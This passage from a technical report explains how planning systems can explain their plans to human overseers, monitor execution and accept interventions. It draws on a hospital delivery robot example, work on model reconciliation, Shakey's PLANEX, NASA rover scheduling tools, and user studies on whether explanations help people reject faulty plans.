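The robot can satisfy any two of these but not all three, because using the south corridor both ways takes 12 minutes. If the nurse asks why the robot doesn't avoid the north corridor altogether, the planner can answer that every plan that avoids it takes longer than 11 minutes. The nurse then has to decide which wish matters least, because a planner can't decide that unless somebody has told it how much each wish is worth.

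These answers are harder to compute, because the planner has to prove that some combinations are impossible. It doesn't have to test all 1,024 combinations of ten wishes, because adding a wish to an impossible combination can't make it possible.

### The smallest change that would make a plan possible

If the storeroom door is locked and the robot can't open it, there is no plan for fetching the kit. A formal certificate could prove this, but a nurse would rather know what to do about it. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) look for changes to the starting situation that would make the problem solvable. Here an "excuse" would be "I could fetch the kit if the storeroom door were unlocked."

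Caglar (2025), in *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems*, defines excuses more generally, using a list of permitted changes, each with a penalty, and a set of plans that the person would accept. An excuse is a set of permitted changes that makes one of those plans optimal, and the best excuse has the lowest penalty. The list must be drawn up carefully. If it includes "kit in ward", the best excuse may be that the robot could deliver the kit if the kit were already there. Caglar also tested whether language models can pick out the more plausible changes when several would work.

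Another approach, by Sreedharan and colleagues, identifies what the robot can't achieve. It simplifies the problem until a plan exists, for example by ignoring locks. It then finds landmarks, which are facts that every plan for the simplified problem must make true at some point, and checks which ones the robot can't achieve in the real problem. For the locked door, the explanation would be that the robot has to get into the storeroom and can't.

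### Correcting the person's model

Sometimes a plan puzzles an overseer because the overseer believes something false. Suppose the north corridor closed for repairs this morning, so the robot now plans to use the south corridor both ways, which takes 12 minutes. The nurse hasn't heard about the repairs and wonders why the robot doesn't take the 10-minute route. If the nurse asks for a plan that uses the north corridor, the planner will find none, and the nurse will be even more puzzled unless told that the corridor is closed.

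Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned this into a general method. **Model reconciliation** means explaining a plan by correcting the differences between the planner's model and the person's. It involves two models:

- *M*ᴿ is the planner's own model, in which the plan is optimal.
- *M*ᴴ is the planner's estimate of the person's model, in which the plan looks impossible or needlessly costly.

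An explanation is a set of corrections, taken from *M*ᴿ, that makes the plan optimal in the corrected *M*ᴴ as well. The best explanation has the fewest corrections. The nurse needs only one, that the north corridor is closed. With that correction, the nurse's model contains only the 12-minute route, so the plan is optimal in that model too.

The smallest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose a third route crosses a courtyard and would take 4.5 minutes each way, or 11 minutes for the whole errand. The robot can't use it because of some steps, which the nurse doesn't know about, but the nurse wrongly believes the courtyard gate is locked. "The north corridor is closed" is still enough of an explanation, because the nurse has already ruled out the courtyard. But if a colleague mentions that the gate is open, the plan looks wrong to the nurse again.

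Chakraborti and colleagues therefore distinguish a *minimally complete* explanation, which contains just enough to justify the plan now, from a *monotonic* one, which no further correction from the planner's model can undo. The smallest monotonic explanation here mentions both the closed corridor and the steps. Caglar associates minimally complete explanations with one-off encounters and monotonic ones with longer relationships. A nurse who works with the robot every day would probably be better off knowing about the steps.

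### The same idea in logic

Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, write both models as sets of logical statements, KBₐ for the planner (the "agent") and KBₕ for the person (the "human"). They then take a claim φ, such as "this plan is valid" or "this plan is optimal", that follows from KBₐ but not from KBₕ. An explanation is a set of statements ε from KBₐ that meets two conditions:

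- φ follows from ε alone;
- φ follows from (KBₕ ∪ ε) ∖ γ, where γ contains the statements that the person has to give up to avoid a contradiction.

A plan is valid if the statements allow at least one course of events in which the robot carries it out and reaches the goal. For a plan of *n* steps to be optimal, the statements must also rule out every course of events in which the goal holds before step *n*. If the robot's waits at the fire door count as steps, the south plan has six steps and the north plan has four. The nurse's statements allow the goal to hold after four steps, so they don't show that six is the minimum. Here ε includes "the north corridor is closed", and γ is "the north corridor is open".

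Read literally, this definition requires ε to mention the courtyard steps too, because otherwise ε alone couldn't rule out a four-step plan through the courtyard. Under the logical version, then, the gossip about the gate doesn't undermine the nurse's belief that the plan is optimal.

An explanation that proves its claim from scratch includes a lot that the person already knows. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore offer several measures of an explanation's size, including the total number of statements and the number that are new to the person. Counting only the new statements seems better when the explanation is for a busy nurse.

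*A Logic-based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (2023), a shorter account of the same work, compares this method with the original search by Chakraborti and colleagues. The older method was faster in most cases but slowed sharply as explanations got longer. On one problem with toy blocks, the older method found an explanation of length three in 62 seconds, while the logical method took 297. When the same problem needed an explanation of length six, the older method took 869 seconds and the logical method took 30.

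### Guessing what the person believes

The main objection to model reconciliation is that nobody can directly observe what the nurse believes. Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the system has the person's model from the start, but in practice that model must be estimated, and a wrong estimate leads to a wrong explanation. If the system wrongly assumes that the nurse has read the notice about the repairs, it will find nothing to correct, and the nurse will remain puzzled.

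A system that is unsure of the person's model can plan for several possibilities. Sreedharan and colleagues compute explanations that work for every model in a set, so the system only has to be sure that the person's real model is in the set. These explanations are longer because they must include whatever is missing from any model in the set. In the extreme case, the system could recite its entire model, which would cover everybody but be too long for anyone to take in.

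Krarup and colleagues' method doesn't use a model of the person. People reveal what they expected by asking about it, so the system doesn't have to guess. But they have to think of the right question, and when they stop asking, the system can't tell whether they have understood the plan or given up. The two methods could be combined. If the nurse asks "why not the north corridor?" and the planner finds no route that way, the system can look for the fact that rules it out and offer that as the correction.

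Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the planner's model is correct and complete, so that only the person can be mistaken. This assumption is more worrying for an overseer. The nurse, for example, may have just walked through the north corridor and know that it has reopened. The explanation is still useful in that case, because it names the fact on which the two models disagree and the nurse can correct it, but the system needs a way to accept the correction.

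Model reconciliation also helps little when both models are the same but the plan is too complicated to follow. And it may not explain why the facts are as they are. Caglar describes robots whose routes pass advertisements because a designer arranged the surroundings that way on purpose. An explanation drawn from the robot's model would mention the obstacles but not the advertising, so Caglar adds the designer's goal.

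### Batteries and other continuous quantities

Most of this work deals with facts that are either true or false, but a real robot must also track quantities that change continuously, such as its battery charge. The 2023 paper tested the logical method on hybrid problems, which combine the two, including problems about cars and generators. It usually took the method less than a second to explain why a plan was valid. The method can't explain why a hybrid plan is optimal, because its logical encoding doesn't include the plan's cost.

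Sarwar uses model reconciliation for people who believe that a hybrid problem has a solution when it doesn't. The program generates possible sequences of discrete steps and uses linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear constraints, to test whether the continuous quantities allow them. If they don't, it looks for an *irreducible infeasible set*, a group of constraints that can't all hold, although any of them could be dropped to make the rest possible. For the kit robot, such a set might be:

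- the battery starts with 8 units of charge;
- the way out uses 5 units;
- the way back uses 5 units;
- the charge can't fall below zero.

The list leaves out the robot's speed limit and the weight of the kit because they have nothing to do with the failure. Each item also suggests a remedy, such as charging the battery or finding a shorter way back.

Sarwar's other method looks for waypoints that any solution would have to pass through. It compares possible routes and extracts the longest sequence of points they share. It then analyses each stretch between these waypoints separately, so the explanation can identify which part of the errand fails.

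### Telling people what they can change

The nurse learns from model reconciliation why the robot won't take the expected route, and from an excuse how to make that route possible. Caglar combines the two in "actionable reconciliation explanations" and shows that joining the shortest explanation to the shortest excuse isn't enough.

In Caglar's example, a robot leaves a room by door A and takes a long route. The person expected it to use door B, but didn't know that door B is locked, that the robot can't open locked doors, or that it can't drive in the dark. The locked door is enough to explain the detour. But to make the shorter route possible, someone must both unlock door B and switch on the corridor lights. A person who has heard only about the lock will wonder why the lights matter, so the combined explanation must also mention that the robot can't drive in the dark.

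Formally, the answer consists of corrections to the person's model and changes to the world. After the corrections, the robot's plan must be optimal in the person's model. Once the changes are also made, the plan the person expected must be optimal in both the person's model and the robot's. Caglar's program looks for the smallest set of corrections after which the changes won't seem excessive to the person. On 25 problems from five standard domains, it took between 8 and 153 seconds on average, depending on the domain, which was about as long as computing the explanations and excuses separately.

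Sometimes no such answer exists, because nothing on the list of permitted changes would help. The list can also include changes that it shouldn't. For example, wedging the fire door open would cut the trip through the south corridor to 8 minutes, and a program that considers only travel time would recommend it.

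## How can an overseer tell that a plan no longer works, and change it?

The facts that the planner relied on can change after the nurse approves a route and the robot sets off. **Execution monitoring** means comparing the observed state with what the rest of the plan needs. The plan record already lists these needs as regressed conditions.

### How Shakey's plan executor worked

Shakey was a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes from room to room. STRIPS made its plans, and a second program called PLANEX carried them out. According to *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, PLANEX had to be able to answer three questions at every step:

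- Have the steps so far produced the expected results?
- Which part of the plan must the robot carry out next to finish the task?
- Can the robot carry out that part in the current state?

To answer them, PLANEX stored the plan in a **triangle table**. The table has a column for the starting state and for each step, and a row for each step and for the goal. A cell holds the facts that its column supplies and that are still true when the robot reaches its row. The developers marked the facts that the row actually needs. With only those facts, the table for the kit plan looks like this:

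| Needed by | Starting state | 1. Go to storeroom | 2. Pick up kit | 3. Go to ward | 4. Put down kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to storeroom | robot in ward | | | | |
| 2. Pick up kit | kit in storeroom; gripper free | robot in storeroom | | | |
| 3. Go to ward | | robot in storeroom | | | |
| 4. Put down kit | | | robot holding kit | robot in ward | |
| Goal | | | | | kit in ward |

These entries are the plan's causal links, sorted by supplier and user. The facts the robot needs from step 3 onward are in the rows from step 3 down and the columns to the left of step 3. This rectangle, which the developers called a *kernel*, contains "robot in storeroom" and "robot holding kit". It holds every fact that a remaining step or the goal needs but no remaining step will supply, so it is the same as the regressed condition.

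*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes how PLANEX used the kernels, which carry the same guarantee as regressed conditions. PLANEX tested the goal first, then the kernel for each step, working backward through the plan from the last step. When it found a kernel whose facts were all true, it carried out that kernel's step and searched again.

Searching backward from the goal lets the robot skip steps that have become unnecessary and correct some planning mistakes. In the six-step plan that first lifts the chair and puts it down again, the kernel for the third step is already true at the start, so PLANEX would skip the first two steps. It wouldn't remove the detour through the lobby, because the kernel for the second leg requires the robot to be in the lobby.

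PLANEX tested facts with a theorem prover, which was slow. But the same fact often appears in several kernels, so PLANEX tested each entry at most once per search. For example, if "robot holding kit" is false, PLANEX can rule out the kernels for both steps 3 and 4.

### Four things that can happen to the kit

Fritz and McIlraith recognised that PLANEX and several later systems were all storing regressed conditions, although none of them described it that way. Their general version works with a plan from any planner, including one that searches forward, because a program can regress the goal through the plan after the planner has finished. The monitor then repeats four steps:

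1. Observe the current state.
2. Check the stored conditions, starting with the goal and moving to longer and longer remainders of the plan.
3. At the first condition that holds, take the next step of that remainder, or stop if the condition is the goal.
4. If no condition holds, make a new plan.

Suppose that the robot has reached the storeroom when one of these four things happens, or when it learns that one has happened:

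| Event | First condition that holds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has moved the chair | robot in storeroom; kit in storeroom; gripper free | Pick up the kit as planned |
| A nurse has already brought the kit | kit in ward | Stop |
| The robot picks up the kit and drops it in the storeroom | robot in storeroom; kit in storeroom; gripper free | Pick up the kit again |
| Somebody has taken the kit to the pharmacy | none | Make a new plan |

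Fritz and McIlraith prove that the monitor takes a step exactly when the remainder of the plan starting at that step is valid in the observed state and no shorter remainder is valid.

The responses are correct, but they can look odd. After the nurse brings the kit, the robot will stay in the storeroom, because the goal doesn't specify where the robot should be. The monitor also doesn't record failed attempts. If a faulty gripper keeps dropping the kit, the condition for picking it up will be true again after each drop, so the robot will keep trying. Fikes describes a useful retry, in which the robot bumps into an unknown box, adds it to its model and finds a way round it. To distinguish this from a hopeless retry, an overseer needs a count of attempts, which the stored conditions don't include.

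Two simpler ways to monitor a plan work badly. A monitor could check only the preconditions of the next action. Before the robot leaves the ward, it would check only that the robot is in the ward, so the robot would drive to the storeroom even if everybody knew it was empty. Or the monitor could compare the whole state with the one the planner predicted, but then it would raise an alarm over the chair.

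*Computing Policy's Regression Expectations in Probabilistic Domains* (Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila, 2020) compares several kinds of check in a simulation. An agent had to build a tower of ten blocks while an arsonist set blocks on fire at random. Stacking could go wrong, so the agent followed a policy, which gives an action for each foreseen state, instead of a fixed sequence. The agent failed nearly every time when it checked only the next action and its effects. It did just as badly when it regressed the preconditions of all the remaining actions but not the goal. When it regressed the goal as well, it failed 13 per cent of the time, which was the chance that a block would fall to the floor and make the tower impossible.

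The goal made such a difference because the plan's remaining actions may not depend on a block that is already in the tower. The goal is then the monitor's only indication that the block still matters.

### Whether the plan is still the best one

The stored conditions can't show that a better plan has become available. If somebody wedges open the fire door just before the robot sets off on the 10-minute north route, the south route will take only 8 minutes, but none of the conditions involves the door.

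Fritz and McIlraith's extension also tracks alternatives to the chosen plan. When an A* search finishes, it leaves a list of partly explored plans. For each of these, the program stores regressed formulas for whether its steps are possible and for its estimated cost. It also stores a regressed formula for the chosen plan's cost. When the observed state differs from the predicted one, the program identifies which facts have changed and recalculates only the formulas that include them. It triggers replanning if an alternative is possible and now has a lower estimated cost than the chosen plan. The formula for the south route would include the fire door, so wedging the door open would prompt the robot to replan.

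They tested this on nine problems in which a buyer drives between markets, by making 2,574 changes to prices, demand and other facts:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The plan is still the best | 1,785 |
| The plan no longer works | 105 |
| There may be a better plan | 684 |

The check was on average 209 times faster than replanning, and slower in only 8 cases. In 545 cases no relevant fact had changed, so there was nothing to recalculate. Fritz's *Monitoring the Execution of Optimal Plans* also describes a version for plans whose actions have uncertain outcomes. A typical change required the program to recheck only about one in 2,600 of the conditions that mattered to such a plan.

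The planner has proof when it reports that the current plan is still the best, but its report that there may be a better plan is only a warning, because its estimates for unfinished alternatives are optimistic and can make an alternative look better than it is. When the planner followed up the 684 warnings, the current plan was still optimal in 340 of them. A false warning takes up some of a computer's planning time, but it would be a nuisance to a nurse. It seems better for the system to replan first and contact the nurse only if the new plan saves a worthwhile amount of time.

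### Plans whose steps can change order

Suppose the robot has bandages, a thermometer and a blanket on its tray, and has to hand all three to a nurse. The order doesn't matter, but the planner has listed them in that order. Before the robot hands over anything, the nurse takes the blanket. The monitor checks whether any stored condition holds. None does, because they all come from a plan in which the blanket leaves the tray last, so the robot makes a new plan although it could carry on by handing over the other two items.

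Muise, McIlraith and Beck, in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, avoid this by monitoring every order that a partial-order plan allows. They call a plan *viable* if the remainder of at least one of these orders would reach the goal from the current state. To find the conditions under which a plan is viable, their program starts with the goal and regresses it over each action that could come last. It then removes that action and repeats the process with the rest of the plan. Different orders often share the same remaining actions, so the program doesn't have to check each order separately. For the tray, one of the resulting conditions is "nurse has blanket; bandages on tray; thermometer on tray", which matches the current state.

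The program then combines all the conditions into a decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions about single facts that leads either to the next action or to the result that no condition holds. If several conditions hold, the diagram gives the action that begins the shortest remaining part of the plan.

To measure the speed of the diagram alone, Muise and colleagues used plans whose steps could be done in only one order, so that both methods gave the same answers. The plans came from five competition domains. On 500 random states per problem, the diagram was 2 to 17 times faster than checking the conditions in turn, and 6 times faster on average. Sometimes this saved only milliseconds, which could matter for a football-playing robot but not for a person watching a screen.

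Flexible order is more useful to an overseer than fixed order because it reduces unnecessary replanning. In the same domains, the partial-order method could continue from up to 2.5 times as many states as the fixed-order one, though this count includes states that can never occur. Those domains allow little reordering. Muise and colleagues built another, in which a random fact became false before every step. The fixed-order plan's success rate fell towards zero as plans grew longer, whereas the partial-order method always reached the goal. They designed that domain to show the benefit, so the result does not show how large the benefit typically is.

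The drawback is the number of conditions. Three items on the tray give seven conditions, not counting the goal, because any combination of the items may still be waiting. Fifteen items give 32,767, and Muise and colleagues found that the method became unwieldy with more than fifteen. No overseer could read a list that long, but a program could still show the nurse the one condition that the robot is currently relying on.

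### What it costs to check a condition

So far we have assumed that the monitor knows the current state, but somebody or something has to observe it. The robot can sense whether it is holding the kit. Before it reaches the storeroom, though, it needs a stock system, a camera or a person reporting by telephone to find out whether the kit is there.

Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, treats this as a question of costs and benefits. In the simplest case, a check is worth

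P(the fact is false) × (value of the best plan if you know − value if you find out by failing).

Suppose the kit is missing on one errand in twenty, and knowing this before the robot leaves would save 6 minutes. Checking first then saves an average of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds, per errand. That justifies looking in a stock system that responds instantly, but not making a two-minute phone call if a minute of the nurse's time counts as much as a minute of delay. If a patient urgently needs the kit, a minute of delay matters far more, and the nurse should call.

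An early check leaves more options open, but its result can go out of date. If the robot is going to check again later, the early check adds only the benefit of knowing sooner. Some problems also disappear by themselves, as in Boutilier's example of a traffic jam on a road that the driver won't reach for hours.

Finding the best schedule of checks is very hard when the checks are unreliable. An exact method took 2.7 hours on a plan with three steps, and Boutilier stopped it after 21 hours on another. He therefore treats each precondition as the only one that could fail, then combines the results. This took about 6 seconds on the first plan, and the value of its decisions was within 5 per cent of the best possible on average and about 17 per cent below it in the worst case. When every precondition was at least 90 per cent likely to hold, all the decisions were optimal. But someone must supply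 the probabilities and costs, and a hospital may have no records to estimate them from.

Even rough guesses would help decide which conditions deserve a person's attention. For the kit robot, "gripper free" doesn't, because the robot can easily check it. "Kit in storeroom" does, because other people can change it, the robot can't see it from the corridor, a late discovery wastes a trip, and a phone call can settle it. When the robot leaves the ward, the nurse's screen could show only that condition and when somebody last confirmed it.

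### What the monitor can't see

The monitor compares the plan with the system's stored information, so it can't detect that a stock list is out of date or that the model omits a locked door. It needs a time limit for each step in case the executor freezes, as the Remote Agent's did.

People can sometimes work out what sensors can't show. In May 2005, the operators of NASA's Mars rover Opportunity noticed that it was moving less than expected as it crossed a dune. They couldn't fully observe the ground around it, but they concluded that it was stuck in loose soil and planned a way out. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) uses this example to show why an agent should explain surprises. A monitor that only rechecked its stored conditions might have found that the rover was still at its starting point, which met the condition for driving, and sent the command to drive again.

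The program that Molineaux and colleagues describe looks for a history that fits the observations. Suppose a rover tries to drive east but stays where it is:

1. The model predicts that the rover has moved, which contradicts the observation.
2. The program can add an event that nobody saw, drop a predicted event, or change an assumption about a hidden fact.
3. If it drops the predicted move, it must explain why the move didn't happen, so one of the move's preconditions must have been false.
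4. One of those preconditions is that there is no pit at the rover's location. The rover can't observe this, so the program assumes that there is a pit.

The program gives priority to explanations that require the fewest changes. In tests on two modified competition domains, an agent reached its goals significantly more often with the program than without it. But the program can infer a pit only because someone included pits in its model. When a problem isn't in the model, the most useful message to an overseer may be that a step has failed twice and the system has no explanation.

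### What an intervention does to the stored conditions

When the overseer intervenes, some of the stored conditions may no longer be correct. How many depends on the kind of intervention.

*Stopping the robot* changes none of them, so the robot can resume after a pause, but it has to observe the state again first. If it stopped while holding the kit and somebody has since put the kit back on the storeroom shelf, it will pick the kit up again. An overseer who wants the robot to abandon the errand has to cancel the goal as well, or the robot may continue when somebody switches it back on.

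*Forbidding an action* removes the condition for every remainder of the plan that contains that action. Suppose the plan uses the south corridor on the way out and the north corridor on the way back. If the nurse forbids the south corridor when the robot is already in the storeroom, the robot can carry on because no remaining step uses that corridor. It can no longer repeat the outward trip by the same route.

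*Adding a goal* can affect every condition or just one. If the nurse also wants a blanket in the ward, no step in the plan supplies it, so "blanket in ward" must be added to all five conditions. The robot has to replan unless the blanket is already there. If the nurse wants the robot back in the ward, only the final condition changes, because putting the kit down already requires the robot to be there. This change prevents the robot from waiting in the storeroom after somebody else has delivered the kit.

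*Editing a step by hand* affects the conditions for that step and everything before it. The program can recalculate them by regressing from the edit back to the start, which takes one simple operation per step, so it can warn the overseer at once if the edit breaks the plan. For example, if the nurse deletes the return trip, the condition before the pick-up requires the robot to be in the ward and the storeroom at the same time.

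An overseer can also correct a fact. This changes the state that the monitor compares with the conditions, but not the conditions themselves. In the case of the missing kit, the nurse only has to enter that the kit is in the pharmacy, and the monitor will detect that the plan no longer works.

### Repairing the plan or starting again

When no stored condition holds, the system can repair the old plan or make a new one. PLANEX tried to repair the plan by giving STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal, so that a short extra plan could bring the robot back to some point in the original one. In one of Fikes's scenarios, the robot finds a closed door on its way to fetch a box, and STRIPS plans a way round through two other doors. Once the robot and the box are in the right room, the robot carries out the last step of the original plan.

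Repair can also produce a detour. Suppose the robot is in the storeroom, the kit is in the pharmacy, and the robot can drive directly between any two of the storeroom, the pharmacy and the ward. It can drive to the pharmacy, pick up the kit and drive to the ward, where it only has to put the kit down. Or, after picking up the kit, it can drive back to the storeroom, where two steps of the old plan remain. Both routes rejoin the old plan in three steps, so a program that looks only for the shortest way back to that plan could choose either. The route through the storeroom takes five steps in total instead of four.

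Repair isn't reliably faster either. Fritz and McIlraith cite a 1995 result by Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler that reusing a plan is as hard as planning from scratch in the worst case, even if the old and new problems are very similar. Small repairs may still be quick in practice.

A repaired plan is more familiar to an overseer than a new one. A nurse who approved the old plan can concentrate on the steps that have changed. A new plan may be better, but the nurse has to read all of it and may not see which differences matter. The system could make both plans and show how much time the new one would save.

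### How NASA's operators changed their rovers' plans

People at NASA have had to approve and change automated plans under time pressure. After the rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004, a team on Earth had 19.5 hours each Martian day to study the latest data, choose observations, and plan a rover's next day. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the program that helped them. "Mixed-initiative" means that the person and the program share the planning.

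MAPGEN didn't use regressed conditions. It represented the start and end of each activity as variables, linked by constraints such as "these two measurements must be at least 30 minutes apart" or "don't move the arm while the rover is driving". While the operator edited the plan, the program kept enforcing the constraints. Operators could:

- add, delete or edit activities and constraints;
- drag an activity to another time, within the limits that the constraints allowed, while the program shifted other activities to fit;
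- take an activity out of the plan and put it in a waiting area;
- ask the program to plan everything, to add selected observations, or to place one activity near a chosen time.

When an operator wanted to swap two activities that couldn't overlap, a special move temporarily removed the order the program had chosen for them. After every change, the program kept the new plan as close as it could to the old one.

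The option to plan everything fitted in nearly as many observations as possible, but operators rarely used it. They had to defend each plan at an approval meeting with scientists and engineers, and a plan the program built all at once had no structure they could easily explain. Such plans also ignored preferences nobody had managed to write down, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing. Operators preferred to add a few observations at a time. Bresina and colleagues report that the resulting plan was similar, but that the operators understood it because they had watched it being built.

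*Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina, 2007) reports that the mission was still using MAPGEN after more than two years. The paper suggests that an overseer may learn more from building a plan in small pieces than from an explanation of the finished one. It is a report from developers who used the program for real work, not a controlled experiment.

The tools for the rover Perseverance address a different difficulty, that of working out why an activity is missing from the schedule. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) described them in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, shortly before the rover landed. A scheduler called Copilot places activities one at a time in order of priority and never moves them afterwards. If an activity is in the wrong place, users can usually see which constraint is missing, but it is much harder to see why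 an activity was left out. The cause may be an earlier activity or something the scheduler adds by itself. For example, heating an instrument on a cold morning could drain the battery too far.

A second tool, Crosscheck, looks for the cause in two stages:

1. It finds the point at which the activity stopped fitting. If the activity was 40th in order of priority, Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only about the first half of the activities ahead of it. If the activity fits, the obstacle is in the other half, and Crosscheck keeps halving the range until it has found the point.
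2. It finds the constraints that conflict there. For each constraint, it lists the times that would satisfy it. If every constraint allows some time, it looks for pairs that have no time in common, then for groups of three, and so on.

Suppose a photograph requires daylight between 10 and 11 o'clock and the robotic arm, which is busy until 11. Either requirement can be met alone, but not both together. Crosscheck would identify this pair, and the user could then change either the time window or the activity that occupies the arm. In the worst case, the number of groups of constraints to test doubles with each constraint added.

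Copilot was meant to prepare the team for a version of the scheduler that would run on the rover and could adjust the schedule when an activity took more or less time than expected. On an earlier Mars mission, activities had finished on average 28 per cent sooner than predicted. An onboard scheduler can use this spare time, but people then approve a set of activities, priorities and constraints instead of an exact schedule. They need the ground tools to predict what the rover will do with these inputs and to reconstruct what it did.

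### How long a person has to intervene

An overseer has to intervene before the robot takes a step that nobody can undo. If the kit robot is about to drive through the isolation room, the nurse has to stop it before it opens the door. If it reaches the door two minutes after leaving the ward, the nurse has two minutes to notice the problem, decide and press the button, even if the whole errand takes ten.

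For most plans, the loss from abandoning them grows gradually. In one of Boutilier's test problems, completing the original plan is worth 20 points, while the best alternative is worth 12 before the first step, 8 before the second and 4 before the third. He suggests concentrating the checks on *critical points*, after which abandoning the plan would mean a large loss. Whatever must be true at such a point should be checked before the robot gets there, while the alternative is still a good one.

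A planner could help to find these points by checking, for each step, whether a plan exists that leads from the state after the step back to the state before it. Every step of the kit plan passes this test, because the robot can drive back the way it came and put the kit back on the shelf. But the test covers only what the model describes. If the robot can close doors, opening the isolation room will pass, although closing the door won't undo a patient's exposure to infection. Somebody who knows the hospital has to mark that step as irreversible by hand.

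The robot can then wait for confirmation before a marked step, so that the nurse doesn't have to press a stop button in time. It also needs a default for when nobody answers. Waiting at the isolation room door could delay a kit that a patient urgently needs, and going ahead could expose somebody to infection. A better default would be to take the ordinary corridor.

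## Do explanations make people better overseers?

A nurse may have only two minutes to stop the robot before it opens the door of the isolation room. An explanation helps if it makes the nurse more likely to accept sound plans, reject faulty ones and intervene in time. Most studies of plan explanations have measured something easier, such as whether people understood the plan or liked the explanation. The best evidence on whether explanations help people reject faulty plans comes from experiments in which people supervise unmanned vehicles, and the results are mixed.

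### Why trust and satisfaction are poor measures

Suppose a nurse reviews 100 plans, 10 of which are faulty. Without explanations, the nurse accepts 70 per cent of the sound plans and 40 per cent of the faulty ones. The hospital tries two kinds of explanation. A persuasive explanation raises acceptance of both sound and faulty plans by 20 percentage points. An informative explanation raises acceptance of sound plans by 20 points and lowers acceptance of faulty ones by 20.

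| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted (of 90) | 63 | 81 | 81 |
| Faulty plans accepted (of 10) | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 69 | 85 | 89 |

The nurse accepts 87 plans with the persuasive explanations and 83 with the informative ones. If the hospital measured only how much the nurse trusts the robot, the persuasive explanations might well score higher.

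Overall accuracy is misleading too, because sound plans are nine times as common as faulty ones and dominate the total. With the persuasive explanations, accuracy rises from 69 to 85 per cent because overseers make 18 fewer needless refusals, even though they approve six faulty plans instead of four. The explanations therefore do more harm than good if carrying out one faulty plan is worse than nine needless refusals, as it easily could be when a medical kit is needed urgently.

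Researchers who study how people use automation therefore measure two rates. *Correct acceptance* is the share of good advice that people accept, and *correct rejection* is the share of bad advice that they turn down. Reliance on a machine is appropriate to the extent that both are high. Some researchers also calculate *sensitivity*, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, separately from how inclined they are to accept advice in general.

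### What people understand

The causal explanations described earlier help people answer "why" questions. Canal and colleagues showed 42 people two descriptions of the same plan for a pair of office robots. One description listed the steps, and the other summarised them and gave a reason for each. The participants then answered multiple-choice questions about why certain actions were in the plan. More than 80 per cent answered correctly when they had the reasons, compared with about half when they had only the list. With only the list, between 20 and 40 per cent said they didn't know, depending on the question.

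This difference is large, but the text with reasons contained the answers. The survey shows that people can pick out a reason from a sentence PlanVerb generates, which is useful to know because those sentences can be clumsy. The survey didn't include a faulty plan.

Vasileiou and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps people correct a faulty plan. They recruited 100 people online to plan a delivery by truck and told them that the truck used one gallon of fuel per mile. It actually used two, so it would run out of fuel on the direct route and had to refuel in another city. Everyone whose plan contained this mistake was then told which of their actions were wrong. Half the participants also received an explanation in text and animation. Of the participants remaining in each group, 32 of the 35 who received the explanation corrected their plans, compared with 9 of the 37 who did not.

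The comparison slightly overstates the explanation's benefit, because the people without it didn't know the true fuel consumption and had to guess. The researchers had also planted the false belief themselves, so they knew exactly what to correct. The planner was always right, so a participant who just followed its suggestions would have done well. Vasileiou and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, with simpler plans drawn on maps, in which people understood corrections of this kind and thought they needed them.

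Eifler and colleagues tested their explanations of conflicting wishes in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), with about 100 online participants in each of three planning domains. Participants who could ask why a plan lacked some property, and learn what they would have to give up to get it, found better compromises than those who couldn't. Finding such compromises is close to what an overseer does when choosing among valid plans. These participants, too, could rely on the planner's model.

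Sometimes seeing the plan is enough. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) built Polaris, a tool for programming a robot by giving it goals. It displays the planner's output before the robot starts. In a test with 32 people, the display helped them write better programs. For example, someone who asks for "kit in ward" and sees that the plan has the robot leaving it by the entrance can still change the goal to a particular bed.

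### What people like

Two other studies of plan explanations relied on participants' reports of their own experience. Krarup and colleagues gave 20 volunteers a warehouse plan to explore. All could ask contrastive questions and see a second plan, but only ten saw a coloured comparison of the two plans and their costs. On a five-point satisfaction questionnaire, the median answer was 4 with the comparison and 3 without it. Volunteers who saw the comparison also asked more questions, an average of 5.1 compared with 3.7.

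The difference was statistically significant, but the test appears to have treated every answer as if it came from a different person, which overstates the evidence from 20 people. Both groups also saw alternative plans, so the study compares two ways of displaying a contrastive answer and does not show whether a contrastive answer is better than none.

The Ulm developers of the home-cinema assistant got a less encouraging result when they had 59 people follow its instructions for connecting a television, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a satellite receiver. Thirty of them also saw two explanations of what a step was for. These people were slightly less confident that they had connected everything properly (4.50 on a five-point scale, against 4.66 for the others), and they liked the assistant slightly less. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The explanations appeared without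 anyone asking for them, which may have annoyed people who just wanted to continue with the task.

Some participants said they were certain the system would work although they had forgotten to connect some of the cables. An explanation that made them less confident would have helped them, but it would have looked like a failure on a questionnaire about confidence.

### Operators who had to reject bad advice

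In all of these studies, nobody had to catch a planner's mistake. Psychologists working with the US military have tested this more directly. Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model in 2014 that sorts what a machine can tell its operator into three levels, which *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes as follows:

- Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and plans.
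- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it has considered.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and what it is unsure of.

For the kit robot, level 1 would be the four steps and level 2 would include the causal links. The plan record contains much less level 3 information, because it lists the facts that must hold but not how likely they are to hold.

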